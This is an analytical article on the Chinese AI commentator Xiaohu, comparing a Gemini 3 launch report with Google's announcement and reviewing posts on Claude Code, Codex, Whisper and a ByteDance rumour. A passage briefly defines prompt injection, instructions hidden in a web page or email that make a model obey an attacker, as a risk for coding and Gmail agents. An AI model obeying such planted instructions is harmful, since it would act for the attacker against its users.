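# Xiaohu (小互) on model releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

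## Who Xiaohu is and what can be read of the commentary

小互 (Xiaohu) is a Chinese-language commentator on artificial intelligence who posts news, tips and opinions on X (formerly Twitter). Much of the commentary concerns three American developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding tool Claude Code; and Google, which makes the Gemini models. A daily news digest, Xiaohu.AI 日报 ("Xiaohu.AI Daily"), and a free video-translation program share the name. Chinese readers who don't follow English-language announcements may first learn what a new model can do from a writer like this, so it matters to them whether the writer adds anything to the company's own description.

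### Account, digest and tool

The X account appears under two handles. traeai, a Chinese website that collects and ranks posts and articles about AI, labels the account's feed @imxiaohu, but the posts are at x.com/xiaohu. The stored record of a 23 April post by 小互 (2026) links the two handles, since it includes both the @imxiaohu label and a copy of the X page, which shows the name 小互 and the handle @xiaohu. Perhaps the owner changed handles and the label still shows the old one.

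It is less clear who writes the digest. AIToolly, a site that publishes AI news in English, credits the digest, Xiaohu.AI 日报, for the article *Google Unveils Gemini 3*, which doesn't mention the X account. The natural guess is that one person or team writes both the digest and the account, but only the shared name supports it. This matters because the digest supplies the long launch reports (articles or posts that tell readers what a newly released model is and can do), while the account supplies the short, more personal posts. If different people write the two, a contrast between them can't be used to infer how any one writer behaves.

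The video tool is linked somewhat more firmly to Xiaohu. An item on traeai is headlined as 小互's open-source video translator, and the functions in the headline match those of a project that the account xiaohuailabs publishes on GitHub, the code-sharing site. According to SourcePulse's *xiaohu-video-translate*, an entry on a site tracking open-source projects, the program downloads a foreign-language video, transcribes the speech with OpenAI's Whisper model, translates the transcript into Chinese, tidies the subtitles and burns them into the picture. The user starts the process by typing one sentence into a coding tool such as Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI. The project had 608 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) about a month after its creation, and its MIT licence lets anyone reuse the code, including commercially. SourcePulse found no maintainer's name in the project's documentation.

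The tool runs inside the products that 小互 writes about, which gives some reason to expect that whoever built it knows them first-hand. This doesn't show that any particular launch report drew on that knowledge.

### The trade in AI commentary

Writers who explain AI to the Chinese public have a very large potential readership. *AI博主站上风口* ("AI bloggers catch the wind"; 范, 2026), an August article for the business outlet Haike Finance, cites a China Internet Network Information Center count of 602 million generative AI users in the country by December 2025. That was 353 million more than a year earlier and over half of China's 1.125 billion internet users. The article describes the bloggers as a bridge between the technology and the public's understanding of it. It contrasts China with the United States, where company heads such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman speak to the public directly and email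 newsletters carry much of the news.

The 602 million are not 小互's audience, though, because the Chinese authorities block X on the mainland. The account reaches people who get around the block, Chinese speakers abroad, and readers of copies on other sites. The bloggers 范 profiles work mostly on the domestic platforms Weibo (microblogs), Bilibili and Douyin (video), and Xiaohongshu (lifestyle).

范 writes that Chinese video platforms share almost no advertising revenue with creators, so bloggers depend largely on commissions from advertisers for paid posts, and that most of AI bloggers' commissions come from AI companies, especially giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Many AI bloggers took promotional work during the Spring Festival of 2026, when Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba were competing to make their chatbots the one that people open first. According to videos about how to become an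 AI blogger, reviewing a Chinese AI product may bring more traffic even without an advertising contract, because the brand may pay to show the review to more people.

The figures for individual earnings are rougher because they come from another blogger, 朱想想, who compiled data on 590 AI accounts on Xiaohongshu. In that data, a blogger with 100,000 followers was paid for about one post in four and earned about 17,000 yuan a month. The best-paid account, with 200,000 followers, earned 330,000 yuan. Courses are the other source of income. Some sell very well, and some have a poor reputation. 李一舟, a design PhD who billed himself as an AI expert, reportedly sold about 250,000 copies of a 199-yuan course before complaints about its quality led to its removal in February 2024.

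范's article describes a trade without naming 小互 or showing what 小互 earns or from whom. Even if its account applied to 小互, the commissions come mainly from Chinese companies, so they would give a blogger a reason to favor ByteDance's Doubao but no obvious reason to favor Claude or Gemini. Anyone who suspects that 小互 repeats American labs' claims for money would need other evidence.

Time pressure is a more likely explanation. According to 范's list of releases, between 17 July and 3 August 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, Google released a robotics model, MiniMax and ByteDance released one new model each, and Alibaba followed with Qwen3.8. OpenAI also announced research results in that period. A writer who covers all of that within a day or so has little to go on except what the companies have published. Some bloggers still manage to write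 quickly and from their own use of the models. 宝玉xp, with 1.14 million followers on Weibo, covers each big release promptly and adds notes from practical use, and karminski-牙医 tests new models as soon as they appear, at a pace that has earned a joking title for overwork. Others stop posting. In July 2026 Nenly同学, a Bilibili creator with 707,000 followers, explained that the channel had gone almost 300 days without a new video because the products had become so easy to use that many of the old tutorials were out of date.

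### What the copies preserve

Most of the readable evidence consists of aggregator copies, which are versions of a post or article kept by another site, often cut, translated or summarised by machine. The main aggregator for the X account is traeai. Its daily page *AI 今日新闻 · 2026-05-22* (2026) ranks 60 items by score and gives each an AI-written summary, a few key points and a link to the original. There is little visible editing, and one of that day's three recommended stories has only a shortened link for a title.

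traeai's page for this commentator, *小互*, gives a total of 30 items but displays 23, and not all of those are posts by 小互. Two come from AI HOT, a daily digest with its own website. One of the two puts Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor, within a point of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at a tenth to a thirtieth of the price. A reader who mistook that strong, unqualified comparison for 小互's could wrongly hold it against 小互. Another entry, the item about the video tool, is about 小互. A post on Agent View, a Claude Code feature, appears twice. That leaves 19 different posts. Five of them have no feed name beside the text, so their attribution rests on their place in the list.

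Nine of the 19 posts concern OpenAI or Anthropic. None concerns Google, so the digest is the only source for his commentary on Google. The nine are mostly about features, usage limits and tips. Only one introduces a new model, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which turns speech into text while the speaker is still talking. That post opens with "第三个模型" ("the third model"), so it evidently continues a thread, but the posts on the other two models are not among the entries. The other ten are a few one-line jokes and posts about Chinese voice models, a rumour about ByteDance, new rules on outbound investment and bots on X.

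Where traeai keeps the Chinese wording, the copy is good evidence of 小互's voice, but it usually stops after about a hundred characters. By the site's count, the Agent View post has about 415 characters, so roughly three quarters of it is missing, including the end, where writers often put reservations. Another post, about over-optimising things, breaks off at "我感觉 opus" ("I feel that Opus"), and the rest of that opinion is available only in a machine summary.

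Those summaries aren't very reliable. One entry reports word error rates, the share of words that come out wrong, for a speech system that beat a rival family of models called CosyVoice. The English summary describes the system as 小互's own technology and its results as "Chinese-to-English", but the surviving Chinese text names no owner and describes a Chinese speaker's voice speaking English. Most likely 小互 was reporting someone else's release, and the software that wrote the summary wrongly credited the system to 小互.

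The scores are no better a guide. traeai gave the two copies of the Agent View post 65 and 58, though their text is practically identical. The highest score shown for any of 小互's posts is 75, for one about business manners in Shenzhen. The short reasons given for low scores (thin information, little practical use) suggest that the score is meant to measure value to developers. It doesn't measure whether a claim about a model is true or how typical a post is of 小互's writing. Nobody outside the site can tell how it chose these 30 items.

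AIToolly's copies have the opposite strengths. *Google Unveils Gemini 3* is long enough to show which topics the digest article covered, in what order, and with what figures, but it is in English, so the tone of the Chinese original is lost. Careful attributions such as "the company describes" may come from the digest or from a translator, and so may enthusiastic adjectives. The article also mentions a score on "human doctoral-level exams", which doesn't show whether the Chinese version gave the test its proper name. The article's final sentence stops partway through the name of a Google subscription.

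The record is therefore better evidence of what 小互 published than of what 小互 left out. If a surviving Chinese sentence contains a criticism or a first-hand observation, 小互 published it. A truncated post with no criticism is very weak evidence that the full post had none. A long English article with no reservations is fair evidence that the original had few, though a translator could have dropped them to shorten the text.

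### What an independent judgement would look like

Launch reports rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. More and more of these tasks require an agent, a model that carries out a job over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and checks while it works.

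The harness can change a model's score. Wallstreetcn's *Understanding Harness Engineering in One Article* (2026) reports a study by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, in which a more sophisticated harness raised the pass rate on coding tasks from 52.8% to 66.5%. LangChain has a commercial interest in that result, but it fits the experience of the software engineer Addy Osmani, who argues in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a decent model in a great harness does better than a great model in a bad one. So a reader told that "the model scores 66% on coding" also needs to know who ran the test and what software was used around the model. A caveat is a statement that limits a result in this way or names something the model does badly. A writer can repeat a company's caveats without having an independent view, so a caveat that the company did not publish is much better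 evidence of the writer's judgement.

The surviving items can be read in two ways. One is that 小互 relays what the labs say. If so, the launch reports should closely follow the companies' announcements, with the same figures, much the same praise, the companies' own terms for the speed of progress, and only caveats that the company had already made. The other is that 小互 adds independent judgement. In that case, the posts should contain things that no announcement would supply, such as a result from personal use, a complaint, an explanation of why a feature matters to someone who has struggled without it, or a check on a claim that others were passing around. Both are interpretations of particular posts and articles, and no known critic or defender of 小互 has argued for either. Both could be right if 小互 relays announcements in the digest on launch day and posts judgements on the account after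 a week of use.

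## Evidence that Xiaohu repeats the labs' claims

One long launch report survives under the Xiaohu name, the Xiaohu.AI 日报 article that AIToolly carries in English as *Google Unveils Gemini 3*. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and has since replaced it, most recently with Gemini 4 in October 2026, but the article is still useful because readers can compare it with Google's own words. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, introduced the model in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, together with Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. The Chinese translation, *Gemini 3 开启智能新纪元* ("Gemini 3 opens a new era of intelligence"; Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, 2025), is dated 19 November.

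The article closely follows Google's announcement. Its three "application scenarios", Learn Anything, Build Anything and Plan Anything, are Google's section headings. The pickleball coaching, the family recipes, the playable science-fiction world and the tidied Gmail inbox are Google's examples. Every benchmark score matches one of Google's, and nothing in the article suggests that the writer had tried the model.

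### Google's praise in the writer's voice

In the article's first sentence, Google is named as the source of the claim that the model is a "qualitative leap" in reasoning, in combining text with other media, and in acting as an agent. The article then presents the rest of Google's praise as fact, without attribution.

Google's announcement doesn't contain the phrase attributed to it, "qualitative leap". The closest phrase is "step-change" (跨越式提升 in the official Chinese), which Pichai and the DeepMind heads apply only to Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The writer may have applied a remark about the mode to the whole model, or the original may have used 质的飞跃, a stock Chinese expression for a big improvement, which the translator made sound like a quotation.

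The article's boldest claim in the writer's own voice is that Gemini 3 Pro's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before it answers, now more closely resembles a human expert's. This goes further than Google's announcement, which credits the model with "PhD-level reasoning" on the basis of top scores on two exams. Those scores measure the model's answers, and a model can reach an expert's answer by steps no expert would take. The announcement doesn't compare the model's steps with an expert's.

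Other sentences follow the source more closely. Google promises replies that trade "cliché and flattery for genuine insight", and the article describes the replies as concise and free of flattery. Google calls its new coding platform, Antigravity, an "active partner" for developers and older software a tool, and the article makes the same contrast in almost the same words. Neither sentence in the article attributes the judgment to Google.

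The writer did add one example that isn't in Google's text, saying that previous AIs might explain how to use a formula, while Gemini 3 can explain why it works and where people apply it. The example makes the advance easy to picture, but chatbots had been explaining why formulas work for years. This is the article's only comparison of Gemini 3 with older models on a concrete task, and it makes the older models look worse than they were.

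### What the scores measure

The 41% comes from Humanity's Last Exam, which appears in the article as "human doctoral-level exams". It is a set of about 2,500 questions that specialists in many subjects wrote to be hard for AI models, not an exam set by a university. "Without tools" means the model couldn't search the web or run code. The article's name for the exam may blend two phrases from one sentence of the official Chinese text, where 博士水平 ("doctoral level") comes just before 人类终极考试 ("humanity's ultimate exam").

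Deep Think scored 41.0%. The article leaves out the 37.5% scored by Gemini 3 Pro, the model that people could use that day. It also places Deep Think above "all other publicly available AI models", which wrongly implies that Deep Think was publicly available. Google was giving it to safety testers first and expected to offer it to subscribers of AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, some weeks later.

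The 41% was still a real advance. The page *o1* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists OpenAI's o1 of December 2024 at 8% on this exam and the best score so far at 55%. Test conditions may differ between these figures, but such a comparison would have shown readers how fast models were improving. The article gives no earlier model's score and conveys speed only through words such as "leap" and "breakthrough".

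Gemini 3 Pro scored 1487 Elo on WebDev Arena, where people ask two anonymous models to build the same web page or app, then vote for the result they prefer. Elo, a rating method from chess, converts these wins and losses into points. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, so 1487 doesn't show how far ahead of a rival the model is unless the rival's rating is also given. A model that leads another by *d* points has an expected win share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

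The article gives Gemini 3 Pro's scores as 54.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified. It introduces them with "relevant technical evaluations show", so readers can't tell who ran the tests. Terminal-Bench 2.0 measures the share of tasks a model completes as an agent in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. SWE-bench Verified uses 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and measures the share a model solves by changing the code so that the project's tests pass. Both scores also depend on the harness, the software that lets the model work as an agent, and the article doesn't describe the one Google used.

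In the article, Xiaohu calls all three coding results "new records". In his announcement, Pichai puts the model at the top of the leaderboard for WebDev Arena. For Terminal-Bench he gives the score without a ranking, and for SWE-bench Verified he claims only that Gemini 3 Pro greatly outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's own earlier model. The SWE-bench result was not a record, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher in Google's comparison table for the launch, at 77.2%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 76.3%. The gap to Claude is about five problems out of 500, which matters little to anyone choosing a model.

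The mistake may have come from translation. Chinese writers often use 新高 ("new high") for a company's best result to date, and a translator could easily have turned a new high for Gemini into a record across all companies' models. The official Chinese text wouldn't have misled the writer, because there too Pichai and colleagues compare the SWE-bench score only with 2.5 Pro. On WebDev Arena, they say only that the model is among the leaders (名列前茅), a weaker claim than in the English.

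The last test, Vending-Bench 2, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices and tracks its money, and the one with the most money at the end wins. Google reports that Gemini 3 came first, with significantly higher returns than other leading models. In the article, the writer calls the business a "virtual company" and says the result demonstrates "stable long-term planning and strategic execution". The writer then describes Gemini 3 as drawing up a year-long business plan, tracking its execution and adjusting the strategy. Google also extrapolates from the result, but to smaller jobs, such as booking local services and sorting email.

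Launch-day records also go out of date quickly. Six days after Gemini 3 was released, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called its new model the best in the world for coding and agents. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5, with comprehensive improvements in programming performance* (2025) told Chinese readers that the model had beaten Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on tests including SWE-bench. OpenAI had released its own coding model in between, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, described Anthropic's release as an attempt to retake the crown. By the following spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*.

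The article's general message is more accurate than its details. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Google's model of 18 November 2025 has 153 points, Claude Opus 4.5 has 152, and an OpenAI model from October 2025 has 151. Gemini 3 was therefore ahead, but a one-point lead fits badly with talk of leaps, and a year later the model ranks 55th.

### Limits that Google published and the article lacks

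Besides the delay to Deep Think, the article omits that Google released Gemini 3 Pro "in preview", a label companies use for a product they may still change. Google says the model carries out errands under the user's control and guidance. The article instead says the model monitors and corrects itself, and doesn't mention a user.

The article also omits Google's safety section. There, Google reports that Gemini 3 is less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear), more resistant to prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or email so that a model reading it obeys the attacker), and better protected against misuse in cyberattacks. Google also names outsiders who had early access to the model or assessed it, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Apollo. The article mentions only the reduced flattery, and presents it as a point about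 prose style.

That section is also promotional. It calls Gemini 3 Google's "most secure model yet", gives no numbers, and refers readers to a separate technical document for the evidence. Copying it would have done little to caution readers. But the article recommends one agent that runs commands on a developer's computer and another that goes through a Gmail inbox, and prompt injection can do harm in both uses. A sentence on that risk would have been more useful to readers than a third coding score.

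Two apparent faults are probably not the writer's. The article describes Gemini 3 as having a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of "millions of tokens", but Google's figure is one million. The Chinese term 百万级 means "on the order of a million", and translators regularly render it as "millions". The article's final sentence, about the Gmail agent, is cut off after "Google AI". In Google's caption the next words are "Ultra subscribers", so the original most likely told readers that this feature was for paying customers.

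### Other Chinese accounts of the launch

Juya (2025), in *Everything About Google Gemini 3*, covered the same release in a digest for the Chinese messaging platform WeChat, timestamped 6 a.m. on 19 November. This comparison uses English translations of both texts. Juya lists ten benchmark scores with almost no comment and writes "ranked first" beside only two, both for leaderboards that Google said Gemini 3 topped. For SWE-bench Verified, Juya gives only the score. Juya describes Deep Think as "upcoming", pending further safety evaluation.

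Much of Juya's digest covers access and prices. Developers could try Gemini 3 Pro free on Google's AI Studio website, but using it in their own software cost $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, with higher rates for long prompts. In the command-line tool, Ultra subscribers and people with a paid key had immediate access, while others joined a waiting list. The Gmail agent worked only on the US website. Juya also passes on a warning that changing the temperature setting could make the model loop or do worse at mathematics.

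These caveats show that a fast summary can include the limits a company states, but they all concern conditions that Google set or problems it disclosed, so they don't make Juya an independent critic. Juya also calls Gemini 3 the world's best model for multimodal understanding without attributing the claim to Google, and writes that it "is considered" Google's safest model without saying that this is Google's own assessment. The Xiaohu.AI article does a little better at explaining the tests, because it briefly describes what they measure and Juya doesn't.

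In contrast to Juya, the Chinese technology outlets Zhidongxi and ifanr ran headlines that proclaimed a huge lead and a new king. Headlines are weak evidence for this comparison because editors write them to attract clicks, but nothing in the Xiaohu.AI article is as strongly worded. Its tone is clearly more enthusiastic than Juya's, but it doesn't mock rivals, and it leaves out several flattering scores that Google published.

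A writer's excitement is a poor guide to how critical they are. A year later, one day after Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, 钛媒体 published *谷歌新模型拳打GPT脚踢Claude，却没打算让我们用*, whose title describes the new model punching GPT and kicking Claude while the public can't use it. The article celebrates a one-point lead on an index as a return to the throne, but it also reports that only selected cybersecurity defenders had access and that Google ran three of the security tests with the model's safeguards off. In a test by the outside firm Artificial Analysis, it adds, when Carbon didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 11% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know, up from 4% for the previous version. Google had announced that unsupported statements had fallen by about half, and the writer explains that the two figures measure different things. The Xiaohu.AI article is calmer in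 tone but contains nothing like this.

A writer can also take the easier precaution of telling readers that they are getting a lab's own claims. In *GPT-5.5 发布* ("GPT-5.5 released"), a set of notes on OpenAI's announcement, howie warns that the announcement is essentially marketing and positioning, and that its choice of benchmarks serves a story about beating Claude and Gemini. howie then summarises the post faithfully and leaves criticism for elsewhere.

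### OpenAI and Anthropic

The accessible record contains no launch report by 小互 on OpenAI's o1, o3, GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra, or on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 or Opus 5. How 小互 handled those models and the safety findings that came with them is therefore unknown, and it can't be inferred from the Gemini 3 article.

Instead, traeai has short posts about smaller releases. One contrasts GPT-Realtime-Whisper with the original Whisper, which needed a complete recording, and credits the new model with extremely low delay, but the surviving text includes no source or figure for that claim. Another announces that Anthropic is raising Claude Code's weekly usage limit by 50% until 13 July, effective immediately, and that users can combine this with the previous week's 福利 ("perk"), a doubling of the five-hour limit. A third lists the eight forms and three status messages of an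 animated pet in OpenAI's Codex. These posts relay what the labs announced, but a notice about a usage limit could hardly do anything else, so they are little evidence of how 小互 treats a claim that someone might dispute.

### The case for relay

The best defence of the Gemini 3 article is that it gives people who read Chinese but not English a mostly correct and orderly account of what Google has announced. On launch day Google knows far more about the model than anyone else, and outside tests take time. A writer who waited for those tests would leave readers with rumours for days. Epoch AI's index later supported the article's main point, that Gemini 3 was among the very best models.

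Official translations weaken this defence somewhat. Google had published a Chinese text by 19 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents that model in Chinese as the world's most intelligent and the most faithful to human intentions. But most mainland readers can't open Google's sites without the tools that also open X, so a copy on other platforms still reaches people the original doesn't. Google's Chinese text also has flaws that a careful Chinese summariser could avoid. Pichai and colleagues report Deep Think's 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, but omit the English version's note that the ARC Prize organisation had verified the score. They also translate the name of Humanity's Last Exam in two different ways.

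The defence only works if Xiaohu relays the claims accurately, but the article falls short on points that affect what a reader would do or believe. It presents an unreleased mode as available, claims a record that Claude held, and repeats the company's opinions without attributing them. Lack of time doesn't explain these faults, since Juya had correctly reported Deep Think's status by breakfast, and correcting it in Chinese would have taken four characters, 尚未开放 ("not yet available").

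## Evidence that Xiaohu adds independent judgement

Almost everything in the digest's Gemini 3 article could have come from Google. The X account is a better place to look for 小互's own opinions, because several posts there start from a complaint or a joke. Two of the nine posts about OpenAI or Anthropic contain criticism that neither company would be likely to publish, and both criticise Claude.

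### Complaints about Claude

小互 makes the clearer complaint in a post showing a 副屏 ("side screen") that turns each of Claude Code's answers into a more visual page. 小互 writes that Claude Code's long answers are so dense that they are tiring to read, and that its plans can be hard to follow.

The complaint seems to come from using the product, since 小互 writes 给我方案 ("gives me a plan") and shortens the product's name to CC, as regular users do. The benefit of the side screen is only an impression, because the surviving text includes no test of whether people understand the plans better. A page that rewrites an answer could also drop a condition from the dense version, which would matter if the plan involved deleting files.

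It isn't clear who made the side screen. 小互 introduces it with 大概是这种效果 ("it looks roughly like this"), which sounds like someone showing unfinished work. In another post, which traeai preserves only as a machine summary, 小互 apparently planned to release an illustration skill (a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job) as open source but delayed it because it wasn't ready. If 小互 built the side screen too, that would be stronger evidence of first-hand knowledge than the complaint, because few people write software to fix a problem they have only read about.

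The other criticism is part of a joke about over-optimising. 小互 had a writing system that worked well, but tried to perfect it every day until it collapsed and "写的跟狗屎一样" ("writes like dog shit"). According to the machine summary, 小互 then guesses that Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, may have gone wrong for a similar reason.

小互 saw the writing system fail and guessed that Opus had got worse. Nothing in the copy suggests that 小互 checked this by giving the same prompts to Opus 4.6 and an earlier version under the same settings. The writing system is also a poor way to detect changes in a model, because its owner changes it every day and any drop in quality could come from those changes. The post is therefore weak evidence about Opus 4.6, but good evidence that 小互 will tell readers when an Anthropic model seems to have got worse.

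A third post probably isn't a complaint from 小互's own use, though it reads like one. 小互 introduces Claude Code's Agent View, which appeared around 12 May 2026 according to traeai's *Agent View*, by saying that people running several tasks previously had to open many terminal windows and tabs, and couldn't tell which tasks were waiting for their confirmation, still running or finished.

Anthropic's announcement, *Agent view in Claude Code*, starts from the same problem. It mentions multiple terminal tabs, then promises that users will see which agents are waiting for them, which are still working and which are done. 小互 lists the same three states in the same order, mainly changing them from things the new screen shows to things users previously couldn't tell apart. That makes the feature easier to understand, and 小互 may well have had the problem too, but the post can't count as evidence of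 independent experience because Anthropic had already described the problem.

### The ByteDance rumour

The best example of 小互 checking a claim concerns a Chinese company, ByteDance. A claim was spreading on X that ByteDance had quietly closed 30% of its AI projects after an internal strategy review in April, and that everything except its chatbot, Doubao, was shrinking. 小互 opens with 把我看笑了 ("this made me laugh") and, according to the machine summary, goes on to show that the claim is false.

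Only a small part of the post's 905 characters survives in Chinese, and it contains the mockery and the rumour but none of the checking. traeai's short reason for listing the post preserves one finding, that there was no reliable source for the rumour that ByteDance spent more than 8 billion, presumably in yuan, on inference (running its models for users) in 2025. 小互 seems to have checked where the number came from, which is a sensible first step with a viral image and doesn't require access to ByteDance's accounts.

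The rumour's unsourced figure of eight billion yuan a year, or about 22 million a day, was at least plausible in size. gmt8press' *Exposure to byte adjustments AI resource center to shift from consumer products* (2026), a clumsy English version of a June report, estimates one product's computing costs at tens of millions of yuan a day. The text names the product as Douyin, ByteDance's video app, but the very low revenue it gives makes sense only for Doubao. The estimate is also for May 2026, while the rumour was about 2025.

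The June report also describes a real shift at ByteDance. Senior staff had visited Anthropic about two months earlier, and soon afterwards the company began moving AI resources from consumer products to business services. The rumour may have been a distorted account of that shift, or someone may have invented it. The report doesn't confirm the 30% figure, so 小互's objection to the missing source still holds. But anyone who took the post to mean that nothing was changing at ByteDance would have been misled.

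The post shows that 小互 can doubt a popular claim and look for its source, but not that 小互 does this with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. None of the surviving posts questions a benchmark result from any of them. Checking a benchmark is different because it requires access to the model, a suitable harness and enough money to run hundreds of tasks. An easier check, closer to what 小互 did with the rumour, would be to ask who ran the test and whether the company's own table shows a rival ahead. The rumour was also bad news for ByteDance, a large buyer of paid posts from Chinese AI bloggers, though nothing connects 小互 with such payments.

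### Posts that pass on news

In four of the nine posts on the American labs, Xiaohu does little more than tell readers what is available. These include the notices about Claude Code's higher weekly limit and Codex's animated pets, and a post on where to find Codex's friend invitations in the settings.

The fourth explains how to teach Codex a task by demonstration. The user opens the plugin menu, clicks the arrow beside the plus sign, chooses to record a skill, carries out the task on a Mac and stops the recording. Codex then reviews the recording and drafts a skill. The directions are specific enough that 小互 may well have followed them, but someone could also write them from OpenAI's help pages. They don't include a result, such as whether the drafted skill worked when Codex repeated the task.

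Posts like these are useful to people who already use the tools, and there is no reason to expect criticism of an invitation button. But they also show that the account is uneven, because Xiaohu complains about Claude Code's dense answers yet passes on its promotions without comment.

### Anthropic's changing harness

小互's most ambitious post about progress, dated 19 July 2026, concerns Anthropic's harness. Only a machine summary survives, so the wording can't be treated as 小互's. According to the summary, the old harness resembles a pipeline with a fixed sequence of stages, and Anthropic is replacing it with a strategy that adapts as the work goes on, because better models have made the old assumptions false.

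For example, if a model can't build a whole program in one go, engineers might divide the work into stages, such as planning, coding one feature at a time, and testing. Each stage compensates for something the model does badly. A later model may be able to keep track of the whole job, and then the forced division wastes time and money. It can even make the result worse if the model would do better working in a different order and the harness prevents it.

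Anthropic had published this argument in March, in Rajasekaran's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026). Rajasekaran reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in. The harness therefore periodically cleared that text and started a new session with notes on the work so far. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also stopped dividing the coding into short rounds, but kept a separate agent to check the work because it still helped on tasks at the edge of what the model could do.

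That covers the failed assumptions in 小互's post but not the adaptive strategy, because in March an engineer was still removing the outdated parts. Later material fits the adaptive strategy better. *A Harness for Every Task* (2026), a June article in English and Chinese, describes Claude writing a harness for each job as it arrives and putting several copies of itself to work. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, two heads of Anthropic's developer platform discuss "strategies", Jiang's term for higher-level harnesses that give different parts of the model's output different jobs. The summary's 动态策略 ("dynamic strategy") is close to that term. 小互 was probably relaying something Anthropic staff had said or written that summer, but the summary doesn't name a source, and the similar wording in the podcast could be a coincidence.

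The idea wasn't new to Chinese readers by July. Wallstreetcn had reported on 2 April that Anthropic was dismantling its older frameworks. A Chinese developer's guide, *从Harness Engineering，再到 Trellis 落地* ("From harness engineering to putting Trellis into practice"), also quotes Anthropic's point that every part of a harness contains an assumption about what the model can't do alone.

The summary's account of progress flatters Anthropic, since the old harness fails only because the models have become so good. Two other commentators complicate this account. *Harness Ineffectiveness and Shortcoming Discovery in Model Iteration* describes a hypothetical harness built around three weaknesses of model A. Model B doesn't have them, so the harness holds it back, but B has three new weaknesses that need their own remedies. If that is right, engineers will keep rebuilding harnesses as models improve.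 *Anthropic's Harness Direction* (2026), a commentary on another of the company's engineering posts, stresses what should stay fixed. It compares the software around an agent to a small operating system, with stable connections between parts that engineers can swap. 小互 may have made either point in the full post, but the summary describes only a rigid system giving way to a flexible one.

### GPT-Realtime-Whisper

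小互 explains progress in speech recognition in a similar way, and in this case some of the Chinese text survives. 小互 uses a contrast with the original Whisper to explain in two sentences what has changed and why it matters for uses such as live captions.

OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), published on 7 May, lists this model third, which explains why 小互 calls it "the third model". The first, GPT-Realtime-2, holds spoken conversations, and the second translates speech from more than 70 languages into 13. The comparison with the original Whisper may be 小互's own addition. The video translator that shares the Xiaohu name uses Whisper on finished videos, where the older design is adequate, so its maker would know the difference well.

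Live transcription can be less accurate because the model prints words before hearing the rest of the sentence, which often clarifies an unclear word. *GPT-Realtime-Whisper*, OpenAI's developer page for the model, describes it as meant for uses where developers need to balance delay against accuracy. The available text of 小互's post breaks off in the middle of praising the very low delay, with about two thirds of the post remaining, so the rest may mention this trade-off.

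Another Chinese commentator, 宝玉, covered all three models in one post, starting with what each was for. traeai's *GPT Realtime Whisper* gives that post 89, OpenAI's announcement 92 and 小互's post 55. The scores evidently favour complete coverage of a release, but 小互's comparison does more to explain why the new transcription model is different.

### Forecasts and worries

In the posts on Agent View, the harness and GPT-Realtime-Whisper, 小互 describes progress by explaining how things used to work and then giving the improvement. In the surviving text, 小互 doesn't predict what models will do next year or say whether the pace is too fast. The closest thing to doubt is the Opus joke, which allows that a newer version can be worse.

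No accessible post by 小互 discusses artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), job losses, a pause in development or the danger of models acting against their users. In one post on regulation, 小互 links new Chinese rules on outbound investment to Manus, an AI agent start-up with Chinese founders that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025, and jokes "出海可以,但是不能出卖" ("going overseas is fine, selling out is not"). The rules bar investors from taking abroad technology and data whose export the state has banned. This concern is about who controls the technology rather than whether the models are safe.

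The 19 posts don't show that 小互 ignores the risks. Even if they were a random sample and one in ten of all 小互's posts concerned risk, there would be a 14% chance (0.9^19) of seeing none. They are also a small part of 小互's output. traeai stored two posts from 23 April alone, and at that rate 小互 would have written about 175 by 19 July.

The sample isn't random either. traeai's *AI 今日新闻 · 2026-05-29* (2026) describes its daily items as news about AI technology and products, and its first recommendation that day was about making a code editor's indexing faster. A post worrying about jobs would fit badly there. The filter isn't strict, since the page for 小互 includes one-line jokes that scored 20, but it doesn't display either of the two posts from 23 April, which scored 5 each. One of those posts is a pair of pictures with no words, and the copy preserves only links to the images, so a text search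 would miss a chart of job losses or a screenshot of a safety report posted that way.
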